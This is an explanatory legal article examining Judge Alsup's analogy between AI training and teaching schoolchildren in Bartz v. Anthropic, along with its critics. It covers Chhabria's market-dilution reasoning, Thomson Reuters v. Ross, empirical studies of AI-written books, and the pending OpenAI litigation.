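# Judge William Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write, and its critics

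## What did Judge Alsup liken to teaching schoolchildren, and in what case?

In June 2025, US federal judge William Alsup likened training AI on books to teaching schoolchildren to write. He made the comparison in Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright case in which three authors sued the AI company Anthropic for copying their books to train its chatbot, Claude. They argued, among other things, that this training would cause a flood of new works competing with theirs. Alsup assumed it would, but rejected the argument, comparing it to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Fair Use*, 2025, p. 28). He wrote that copyright law doesn't protect authors from either kind of competition.

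Alsup was comparing two complaints about competition. He did not write in that passage that a language model learns the way a child does. He came closer to saying so about fifteen pages earlier, where he likened training to people reading books and later writing their own. But there he was discussing the purpose of the copying, which copyright law treats separately from its effect on the market.

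Alsup sat on the federal trial court for Northern California, in San Francisco. In 27 years as a judge, he presided over Google v. Oracle, about Google's reuse of parts of the Java software platform, and Waymo v. Uber, about trade secrets in self-driving cars. Santa Clara Law noted both cases when it honoured him in January 2026.

### The authors and the library

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The case concerned nine of their books, all of which Anthropic had copied without permission. Bartz writes thrillers, including *We Were Never Here*. Graeber and Johnson write non-fiction. Graeber's best-known book is *The Good Nurse*, about murder in medicine, and Johnson's *The Feather Thief* is about a natural history heist.

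Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* describes how Anthropic acquired books. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of its founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. Anthropic then downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library, that June, and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022. The more than seven million pirated copies included six of the nine books in the suit. Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but it preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog."

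Anthropic later became less keen on pirated books "for legal reasons", and in February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences, let those conversations lapse, and turned to distributors and retailers. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic also bought and scanned all nine of the authors' books this way.

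Anthropic put both pirated and scanned files into a central library that it meant to keep "forever", and it kept books there even after deciding never to train on them. Alsup treated these library copies separately from the training copies, which engineers made from them to build a model.

### Four kinds of copying

A large language model, the kind of program underneath Claude, takes in text and responds with text. It works by estimating which fragment should come next, and it makes the estimate with a very large set of numbers. Training is what sets those numbers. The program runs through an enormous body of writing, trillions of word fragments in this case, and adjusts the numbers over and over until its estimates fit the writing better. Each book that Anthropic picked for this went through four kinds of copying:

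1. Engineers copied the book out of the central library into the set of texts for training. This was the working copy.
2. They stripped out headers, footers, page numbers and other repeated or low-value text, which left a cleaned copy.
3. They converted the cleaned copy into tokens. A token is a short run of characters, often a word or part of a word, with a number assigned to it from a dictionary that Anthropic had made. The book thereby became a long string of numbers that a computer could calculate with, and training copied this tokenised version repeatedly.
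4. The finished model retained text. The authors contended that it held "compressed" copies of the books and could have recited them almost word for word. This retention is what the case means by memorisation.

Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate how many copies all this made.

Alsup assumed, without finding it as fact, that the fourth step happened as the authors described, and he still ruled for Anthropic on training. He gave more weight to what reached users. Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work. He wrote that the case would be different if they had, and that they could still bring such a case if the facts changed.

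Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, which a judge can grant only where the facts that matter are not in dispute. The side that asks for it has to win even when the judge draws every doubtful inference in its opponent's favour. Anthropic also had the burden of proving its defence. Alsup therefore assumed in the authors' favour, without making findings, that the models memorised books, that Anthropic chose their books for the quality of the writing, that a market in training licences could develop, and that competing works would multiply.

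The Authors Guild's response to the ruling, *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, criticised Alsup for hearing the motion before the two sides had finished gathering evidence, especially on harm to the value of the authors' books. That is a reasonable objection to the procedure, but it has less force against the schoolchildren analogy, since Alsup conceded the flood of competing works and held that the Copyright Act is not concerned with it.

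### Four factors and three results

Anthropic's defence was fair use, the rule in section 107 of the US Copyright Act that permits some copying without permission. Courts have no formula for it. They weigh four factors together:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Copying for a new purpose or with a new character, known as transformative use, counts in the copier's favour.
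2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work more than published.
3. The amount of the work that the copier took, which courts judge mainly against what the purpose reasonably required.
4. Market harm, meaning the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

The schoolchildren analogy belongs to the fourth factor.

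Anthropic argued that it had used the books only for training, and that everything it did with them earlier was a step toward that use. Alsup disagreed, and in the *Order on Fair Use* he applied the fair use factors separately to the training copies, the library copies that Anthropic had bought and scanned, and the library copies that it had pirated.

| | Training copies | Bought and scanned library copies | Pirated library copies |
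|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Market harm | For fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative". Only the second factor counted against it, because the books were expressive works.

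Anthropic wanted Alsup to excuse its scanning of print books as a step towards training. He excused it on the narrower ground that the scanning only changed the books' format. Anthropic had paid for the books, destroyed each one as it made the digital file, and shown the files to nobody outside the company, so each file replaced a print copy.

Alsup found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. The downloads, he wrote, had displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy." He refused Anthropic's request for summary judgment and set a trial, but he did not enter judgment against the company because the authors had not moved for summary judgment themselves. He later wrote, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025), that Anthropic would have every opportunity to prove its defence at trial.

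Readers of the ruling have disagreed about whether training was fair use only if Anthropic paid for the books. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* described the ruling as allowing training "as long as the company pays for the books it uses." The Authors Guild understood Alsup to mean that the training copies were fair use however Anthropic had obtained the books, but that the company still had to answer for the piracy. The Guild's reading is closer to what he wrote, because he treated the download and the later training copy as separate acts.

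### What became of the ruling

The Guild also said it had "no doubt that it will be reversed on appeal." No appeals court has reviewed the ruling on training.

Anthropic was the first to seek an appeal. It wanted review only of the rulings it had lost, which were the one on the pirated library and Alsup's decision to let the authors sue on behalf of a class of rightsholders. On 11 August 2025, Alsup refused to halt the case in the meantime. He wrote in the *Order Denying Motion to Stay* that it would be better to hold the trial, due to start on 1 December, and let the loser appeal on a full record.

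The trial never took place because Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Alsup at first declined to approve the deal and questioned both sides, then gave preliminary approval in late September, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Preliminarily Approves $1.5B Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2025). He retired at the end of the year, and the case passed to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín. She approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections, according to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026). The payment is about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers had by then claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). The settlement resolved the claims over pirated books and did not change the training ruling.

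Several appeals followed in August 2026, but none was reported to challenge that ruling. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists two from lawyers who wanted a share of the fees and one from a class member. She objected to the size of the payouts, the lawyers' fees and the exclusion of books without registered copyrights.

In September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled on AI training in a different case, upholding a decision for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool with material derived from Thomson Reuters's case summaries. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Alsup had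 made the same distinction in 2025, when the authors cited the trial court's decision against Ross to him. He pointed out that Ross had trained a tool to find existing court opinions, whereas Claude writes new text.

His ruling therefore stands, but it is a "nonbinding district court decision", in the words of the news site Silicon Canals, so other judges don't have to follow it. Vince Chhabria, a judge on the same court, rejected the schoolchildren analogy within days because AI can produce so many more works than pupils can. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, has cited the ruling as showing "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law." Alsup's decision was narrower. He found that the training in this case was fair use, and the case included no allegation of infringing output.

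The next major test is in New York. Judge Sidney Stein is considering whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of books and news articles in training, the law professor Sag explained in October 2026 in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. The Copyright Alliance (2026) also filed one, which supports the plaintiffs and argues that the defendants are wrong to rely on Alsup's ruling.

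Alsup has made no known public remark on the comparison since the ruling. He spoke at a Santa Clara conference on 30 January 2026, a month after retiring. The newsletter AI Humanist reported his comments on fairness and on damages, which he thought "should be restricted to what harm has truly been caused," but included nothing about schoolchildren.

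## How did comparisons with human learners support his ruling?

Alsup used the schoolchildren analogy only on page 28 of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*, where he discussed market harm. He had already decided on pages 11 to 14 that training was transformative, with the help of a different analogy that compared training to how people read and then write.

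Alsup took the distinction between purpose and market effect from Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith, a 2023 Supreme Court decision on fair use. Under the first factor, a court considers whether the new use could in principle substitute for the original, and under the fourth, it considers actual or potential substitution in the market. Alsup's schoolchildren comparison belongs to the fourth factor, so a critic who shows that AI is nothing like a class of schoolchildren has answered him only on market harm.

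### The authors' brief

The authors suing Anthropic filed their brief opposing summary judgment in April 2025. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz book authors oppose Anthropic's summary judgment motion on fair use* (2025), they argued, as the authors suing Meta had, that downloading pirated books was a separate use from training and could not be fair. Alsup agreed with them about the piracy.

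Alsup rejected the plaintiffs' arguments about training, citing their brief by page. By his account, they argued on pages 16 and 17 that training a model was like training a person, that Anthropic meant its models to memorise creative expression, and that computers should not be free to do what people do. On pages 22 and 23, they argued that AI would produce an explosion of competing works and that Anthropic could have trained its models without their books.

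The authors compared a model to a human learner, which is odd because the comparison seems to help Anthropic. Alsup listed it among their reasons why training was not transformative. They were probably arguing that people ordinarily use books to learn to read and write, and that a company which copies books for an ordinary purpose has not put them to a new use. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. The schoolchildren example appears to have been his own, since he did not attribute it to the authors.

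### Three arguments about the purpose of training

Alsup compared the model with a person before he addressed any of the authors' arguments. He began by describing the use, writing that Anthropic copied the books so that the finished model could respond to new text "as if it were a human reading prompts and writing responses." He called the use transformative, "spectacularly so", and then gave his reasons for rejecting the authors' three objections.

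The authors suing Anthropic said that if training a model was like training a person to read and write, they should be able to stop the company from doing it. Alsup replied that authors can't stop people from learning from their books. Readers may have to pay to get a book, but charging them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing "would be unthinkable." He cited no statute or case for this but appealed to centuries of practice, in which people have memorised books and absorbed their "stylistic solutions to recurring writing problems." He is right about people, but Anthropic made copies at every stage of training, which a person does not need to do to read, so the comparison can't excuse the copying by itself.

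The authors also argued that Anthropic trained its models to capture the creative elements of their books, not just the elements that copyright doesn't protect. Alsup thought this repeated their earlier argument. He said that someone who memorised the modern classics because they were so well written, and then wrote in a mixture of their styles, would plainly not infringe copyright.

His authority was section 102(b) of the Act, which denies protection to ideas, methods, concepts and principles even when a protected work contains them. He cited three appeals court decisions as examples:

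- Nichols v. Universal Pictures (1930), on stage properties and storytelling elements
- Apple v. Microsoft (1994), on the design principles that make software "user-friendly"
- Swirsky v. Carey (2004), on chord progressions and principles of music theory

Section 102(b) answers only part of the authors' point. It excludes from copyright the general lessons about grammar, composition and style that Claude's model had distilled from thousands of works, but not an author's actual sentences. Alsup had accepted for the purposes of the motion that the models memorised the books almost word for word. He responded to this by relying on what reached the public, writing that Anthropic's models had not given users the creative elements of any one book, or even one author's identifiable style. He left open whether copyright could protect such a style.

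Finally, the authors argued that computers should not be allowed to do what people do. They cited *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* (2025), in which Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled against Ross four months earlier. Alsup granted that Bibas seemed to support them. But Bibas had twice stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, which he defined as "AI that writes new content itself."

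Alsup thought a better parallel would be a tool trained on court opinions, briefs and law review articles to produce new legal writing. He cited White v. West Publishing (2014), in which Judge Jed Rakoff found fair use on what Alsup called "facts much like those." The resemblance is weak, because the defendants in White had put lawyers' court filings into searchable databases that did not produce new text.

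This was the least complete of his three answers. Alsup gave a good reason why Ross did not settle the matter, but he did not explain why the law should treat a computer's use of books like a person's. He relied instead on Warhol and on the idea that training was "orthogonal" to anything a copyright owner could rightly expect to control. A court can allow such a use, he wrote, because it promotes progress "without diminishing the incentive to create." It is fair to ask whether a flood of AI-written books would diminish that incentive, but he did not address this until he reached market harm.

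He closed by again comparing Anthropic's models to human learners, writing that "like any reader aspiring to be a writer," they trained on books "to turn a hard corner and create something different." He therefore concluded that any copies the training reasonably required were part of a transformative use.

### The reasoning on page 28

Alsup dealt with competing works in two short paragraphs:

1. The authors conceded that training had not led to exact copies or infringing imitations of their books reaching the public.
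2. They argued that it would still produce an explosion of competing works, such as other accounts of the same events and other compelling fiction. Alsup assumed that they were right.
3. He applied the schoolchildren analogy to their complaint.
4. He concluded that this kind of displacement does not concern the Copyright Act, which exists to advance original works and "not to protect authors against competition." For this he cited Sega v. Accolade.

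Sega is a 1992 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California. Accolade, a video game maker, bought Sega's game cartridges and copied their code to find out what a game needed to run on Sega's console, then sold its own games. The court found that the copying was fair use. The decision supports Alsup's general point that a copyright owner can't object merely because copying helped a rival make something new.

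The facts of Sega differed from those in Alsup's case, however. Accolade was looking for technical requirements, which copyright does not protect, whereas Alsup accepted that Anthropic wanted the authors' books for their creative expression. He knew how narrow Sega was. When Anthropic relied on it to excuse its piracy, he answered that Accolade had bought its cartridges and copied them "solely in order to discover the functional requirements for compatibility."

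Alsup used the schoolchildren analogy to apply Sega to the authors' complaint. Nobody thinks a novelist can sue a school because its pupils grow up to write novels, however many they write. If AI-written books are the same kind of competition, the novelist can't sue over them either. The analogy concerns the competition that follows from teaching, not a teacher's freedom to copy. Section 107 lists "multiple copies for classroom use" among the purposes that can be fair, and Alsup quoted those words earlier in the order, but he did not rely on them here.

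The authors also argued that training without permission caused market harm by depriving them of an emerging market in training licences. Anthropic replied that negotiating licences would cost more than they were worth to it, so it would stop dealing with rightsholders or stop developing the technology. Alsup assumed that such a market could develop, but held that the Act did not entitle the authors to it. This is somewhat circular, because the finding of fair use depends partly on the absence of market harm, and the lost fees are excluded as harm because the use is fair.

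### What remains without the comparisons

One way to test how much Alsup depended on human learners is to strike them out of the *Order on Fair Use*. That leaves several grounds for the ruling on training:

- The authors did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing text, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary of the case, also notes. Alsup relied on this under the first, third and fourth factors. He likened Anthropic's filters to the limits that Google set on how much of a book a user could see in Google Books.
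- Anthropic used the books to build a system that generates text, which is far from the ordinary use of a book.
- Section 102(b) leaves style and technique in general free for anyone to use.
- Training required billions of words. Even with a mix of books and other texts, Anthropic would have needed hundreds of thousands of books for each model, so Alsup found it reasonable to copy whole works.
- Sega supports the principle that copyright does not shield authors from competition, and Alsup held separately that they had no right to a market in training licences.

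The absence of infringing output is the most important of these. Because of it, the finding of transformative use would probably stand without the reader analogy. Excluding comparisons with people would remove Alsup's answer to the authors' first argument, but it would also remove that argument, which was itself such a comparison.

Alsup's ruling depends more on the schoolchildren analogy, because he assumed the explosion of competing works would happen and needed a legal reason to disregard it. His only other support for disregarding it was a statement of principle and a citation to a case about video games. If he had counted the explosion as market harm, he would have had to weigh it against a highly transformative use, which he never did.

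### The limits he set

Alsup qualified the reader analogy almost immediately, saying that readers may have to pay for access to a text. He was stricter about piracy, writing that a person who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop." Anthropic had said much the same at the hearing: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose."

He also doubted that any later fair use could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book that was for sale, even if the copier immediately used it for training and then discarded it. But he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its pirated books for other uses. The remark is therefore dicta, meaning that the result did not require it and it does not bind other courts.

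Alsup's reservation about infringing output, which he made under both the first and fourth fair use factors, matters more for a model than for a pupil. He assumed that the model had memorised the books and that Anthropic's filtering software kept them from reaching the public.

Neither side had raised several other questions, including the later steps that refine a model after its initial training and any copies of books used in the filtering software, so the ruling did not cover them. The authors had also based their claims only on the right to reproduce their books, not on the separate right to prepare derivative works, such as translations and abridgements. Alsup did not decide whether that choice mattered for the training copies. He also did not approve copies that engineers had made from the central library for purposes other than training, since Anthropic had "dodged discovery" about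 them.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross and the appeal

The authors' best precedent, Thomson Reuters v. Ross, concerned a much smaller body of text. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross asked for a licence to use Westlaw's content to train a legal search engine, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase. Each memo contained a legal question and passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The drafters had used Westlaw headnotes to write the questions.

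Bibas compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the memo questions and the original opinions, and found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them. He also rejected Ross's fair use defence. On market harm, he held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough," as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported.

That is hard to reconcile with page 28, where Alsup held that the authors had no right to a market in training licences. The conflict remains even though generative AI differs from a search tool, because a publisher can sell training data to the makers of either. Alsup did not mention Ross when he discussed licences.

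The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld Bibas's decision on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Ross had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose" and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched. She wrote that Ross's tool was not generative AI because it "would not create any new expression" and only returned passages from existing court opinions.

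Her ruling does not bind courts in California or New York, and readers disagree about how far its reasoning should reach. Law360 reported that copyright lawyers expect opponents of other AI companies to test it almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should worry these companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, argued that the model's purpose mattered more to the court than its presence.

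Brinsa's reading fits the opinion and exposes a weakness in the reader analogy. Alsup had written that authors can't exclude anyone from using their works "for training or learning as such." Taken literally, that would have protected Ross, but Ross lost even though Montgomery-Reeves described its program as "effectively learning to recognize patterns." A lawyer who studied Westlaw's headnotes could open a rival research service and use everything she had learned, but she could not copy thousands of the headnotes into a training manual for her staff.

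## Does the comparison fail because AI can produce so many competing works?

On 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the schoolchildren analogy in his ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, a similar case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama language models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" creating a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He called the analogy "inapt" and no basis for "blowing off the most important factor in the fair use analysis", by which he meant market harm.

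The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, has criticised the same sentence. Like Chhabria, it points to the speed and scale at which AI produces text, and it adds that a model can regurgitate the works used to train it. Speed and scale are harder to answer than regurgitation, which is a poor objection to this analogy. A pupil who grew up to publish somebody else's novel would also infringe copyright, and Alsup had left open claims over infringing output.

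### What the two judges disagreed about

Chhabria agreed with Alsup on more points than his tone suggests. He ruled for Meta on fair use and found its use of the books highly transformative. He held that authors have no right to a market in training licences, and he dismissed the worry about regurgitation because neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. He was more lenient than Alsup about piracy, since he judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose of training.

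Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether books that infringe nobody's copyright can count as market harm. Alsup accepted that AI would produce a flood of competing books but held that this did not count. Chhabria thought it could count, but the plaintiffs in his case had no evidence of such a flood. Authors must win on both the law and the facts, so neither group of plaintiffs succeeded on this argument.

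Chhabria had already used the difference between teaching people and training a model in Meta's favour. Under the first factor, he imagined a professor who copies a book for a student. Meta's copying was different, he wrote, because a tool that anyone can use could "exponentially multiply creative expression in a way that teaching individual people does not." His reasoning is consistent, because the first factor concerns the purpose of the copying and market harm is a separate factor, so the same power to multiply writing could help Meta on one and hurt it on the other.

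### How market dilution works

Chhabria considered three ways in which training might hurt the market for a book. He rejected two of them, regurgitation and lost licence fees. The third was market dilution, which happens in steps:

1. A company copies books to train a model, and the books make the model better at writing long, creative text.
2. People use the model to produce books in the same genres, in far less time than it would take to write them.
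3. Those books take sales from the originals, or crowd the shops so that readers never notice the originals.
4. Authors earn less and have less reason to write.

Chhabria argued that books written by AI can substitute for books written by people without infringing their copyright, as when a reader buys an AI romance novel instead of a human one. He thought dilution had not mattered in earlier cases because they involved either a single new work, whose indirect competition would do an author little harm, or a tool such as Google Books, which could only give access to the originals.

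He expected the harm to vary among authors. He wrote that AI-generated books would hardly reduce Agatha Christie's sales but might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought typical romance and spy novels were more vulnerable to this competition than literary classics, and that news articles might be even more vulnerable.

Meta, like Alsup, relied on the video game case Sega v. Accolade. Chhabria answered that Accolade's games had not benefited from the creative expression in the code it copied, whereas language models are built from patterns in how authors choose and order words. This is a better criticism of page 28 of Alsup's ruling than the argument about the number of competing works, since it undermines the only precedent he cited there.

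The authors suing Meta had barely raised dilution. They left it out of their complaint and their own motion, then pointed to a few pages in an expert's report about AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert, meanwhile, had found no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria listed four questions that the authors had not answered:

1. Can Llama write such books, or will it be able to soon?
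2. Do AI-generated books compete with these plaintiffs' books in particular?
3. How many sales do they take, and is the effect likely to grow?
4. How much smaller would the threat be if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books?

Chhabria predicted that authors with better evidence would often win. Edward Lee, a law professor, told a Senate hearing in July 2025 that Chhabria's remarks on dilution were dicta. Lee was right, because Meta would have won whether or not dilution counts. Alsup's rejection of the authors' dilution argument did affect his result, so there is a stronger case that it is part of his holding.

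### An example with invented numbers

Suppose readers of one genre buy 100,000 books a year, spread evenly over 1,000 titles, so each title sells 100 copies. A teacher then trains 30 pupils, who each write three books, and all 90 come out in the same year. Alternatively, one person uses a language model to generate 3,000 books that year. In both cases, nobody copies any protected text, and readers buy no more books than before.

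| | Titles on sale | Copies sold per title | Sales each original title loses | Sales lost to infringing copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| With the pupils' books | 1,090 | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| With the AI user's books | 4,000 | 25 | 75 | 0 |

If only infringing copies count as substitutes, neither the pupils nor the AI user has done any harm, and Alsup's comparison holds however many books the user generates. If dilution counts, the AI user has done about nine times as much harm as the whole class. Chhabria therefore can't refute Alsup on scale alone; he first needs the legal premise that lawful competition can be market harm.

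His fourth question makes a large difference to the figures. Suppose a model trained only on out-of-copyright books could have generated 2,000 of the 3,000 books. Each original title would then have sold 33 copies even if no copyrighted books had been used for training. Using them reduced its sales by another 8 copies, the same loss the class caused.

A single class may also be too small a comparison. The fourth factor covers the effect of widespread conduct, so it would be fairer to compare all schooling with all AI training. People were already publishing a great many books before ChatGPT. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts new e-books on Amazon at 80,000 to 100,000 a month in 2020 and early 2021, and at about 300,000 by late 2025. That roughly threefold increase is large, but one user may outproduce a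 class by a much wider margin without the whole market growing in proportion.

### Should lawful competition count?

Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, calls dilution "ordinary competition". It argues that the fourth factor covers substitutes for an author's protected expression, not new works that compete for the same readers. It also warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that if readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of *Bridgerton*, its author, Julia Quinn, has no right to keep those books off the market. Kang (2026) quotes both briefs in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

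The *Bridgerton* example is correct but answers a claim that authors need not make. Quinn would be suing the company that copied her novels to build the model, and would cite the rival romances as evidence of the copying's effects. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) points out that a thousand people who read Barbara Cartland and then write romances compete with her without infringing, whereas an AI company has to make copies first. The paper notes that the U.S. Copyright Office has also accepted dilution, while calling it "uncharted territory."

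The Authors Alliance argument is stronger. Copyright gives a novelist no control over genre, subject or style, yet the dilution theory lets her count sales lost to books that share only those things with hers. Chhabria answered that fair use exists to preserve the incentive to write, and that lost sales weaken that incentive whatever the rival book contains. But ordinary competition also weakens the incentive, and the law has always allowed such competition.

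The law professor Matthew Sag raised a different objection in his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He called dilution a set of "speculative collective harms" for which individual rights are a poor fit. In the example above, the user would still have generated 3,000 books if the developer had left one author's novel out of the training data, so it is hard for any one author to say how much the copying of her book harmed her. A court could reply that it must consider widespread copying, which would help answer the objection that the harms are collective, but not the objection that they are speculative.

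Sag does accept that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances. A model tuned to imitate one living novelist seems likely to qualify, and Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested such models.

### Do readers want the books?

The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

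The table gives odds ratios from Chakrabarty and colleagues. A ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage, and a ratio below 1 means they favoured the human one.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary models, quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned models, closeness to the author's style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
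| Fine-tuned models, quality of writing | 1.87 | 5.42 |

The 1.06 figure is too close to 1 to show a preference. For the fine-tuned models, the researchers estimated that general readers would pick the AI passage for quality 70% of the time and trained writers 58% of the time. The median cost of tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81, compared with the $25,000 that the human writers would have charged for a novel of that length. The $81 doesn't include the considerable work of turning raw text into a publishable book.

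These results count against Chhabria's guess that a distinctive style protects famous authors. They are weaker evidence against Alsup, because his case did not involve a model tuned to a single author, and the researchers thought general-purpose models had a stronger claim to fair use. The readers also bought nothing and judged short passages without knowing which were AI-written, and some might avoid a novel they knew was written by AI. But the models date from 2024, so current ones can probably do better than the experiment shows.

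### Are AI-written books taking sales?

Two research groups have looked for dilution on Amazon, and their findings differ. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, sampled more than 330,000 e-books released between 2020 and 2025 and ran an AI detector on over 50,000 of them. More than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. Those books received far fewer ratings, the economists' measure of readership, than human-written ones. Readers still gained a little from the extra choice, an estimated 7% in 2025.

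Authors who were already publishing before language models arrived released more books afterward. In a later version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel add that these authors' output of books without AI text held steady. If dilution were already destroying the incentive to write, that output would probably have fallen.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other works of genre fiction released from January 2023 to March 2026, and matched each book to its daily sales. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of titles but 12.1% of sales. These books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

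The study's most striking result is that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold. It is also the least useful result, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023 and so starts nearly empty. Even a constant flow of new books would make the catalogue 13 times as large after 13 quarters as after the first, and older books tend to sell less.

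A better test compares books at the same age. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues measured revenue up to 90 days after release and found that books with no AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where revenue per book rose 35% and AI had spread later and less than in the other genres. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the researchers call their comparisons associational because genres differ in many other ways.

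The two studies can both be right. Authors may keep writing while earning less, at least for a few years, and self-published genre fiction may suffer before other books do. Both studies depend on the same detector, Pangram, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cautions that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how people produced the text. In the reader experiment, Pangram caught 97% of passages from ordinary models but only 3% from the fine-tuned ones. Some of the books counted as human-written in the two studies may therefore be AI-generated.

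For a court, this is much better evidence than the authors suing Meta had, and it helps with Chhabria's third question, about lost sales. But it does not show which company's model produced the books or whether they compete with a particular plaintiff's work. Most importantly, neither group compared the market with one in which developers had trained only on books they were free to use. Without that comparison, a court cannot tell how much of the harm comes from the copying.

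### The case in New York

Judge Stein may be the next to decide whether dilution counts. His case, In re OpenAI, combines lawsuits by the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule without a trial, and on 6 November he approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Kang reports that 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither. Chamber of Progress, a group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, counted at least 44 that address dilution.

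The Association of American Publishers told Stein that its members risk losing revenue and visibility to AI-generated books. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would make genre authors more worried about OpenAI "substituting for them on Amazon." The remark could matter because Chhabria had seen no sign that Meta built Llama to compete with authors, although predicting an effect is not the same as intending it. The Copyright Alliance also objects to the defendants' use of Chhabria's ruling.

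Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI publicised its support on 30 October by publishing extracts from 20 briefs, including one from the US government. Sag's brief was among them, although he filed in support of neither side.

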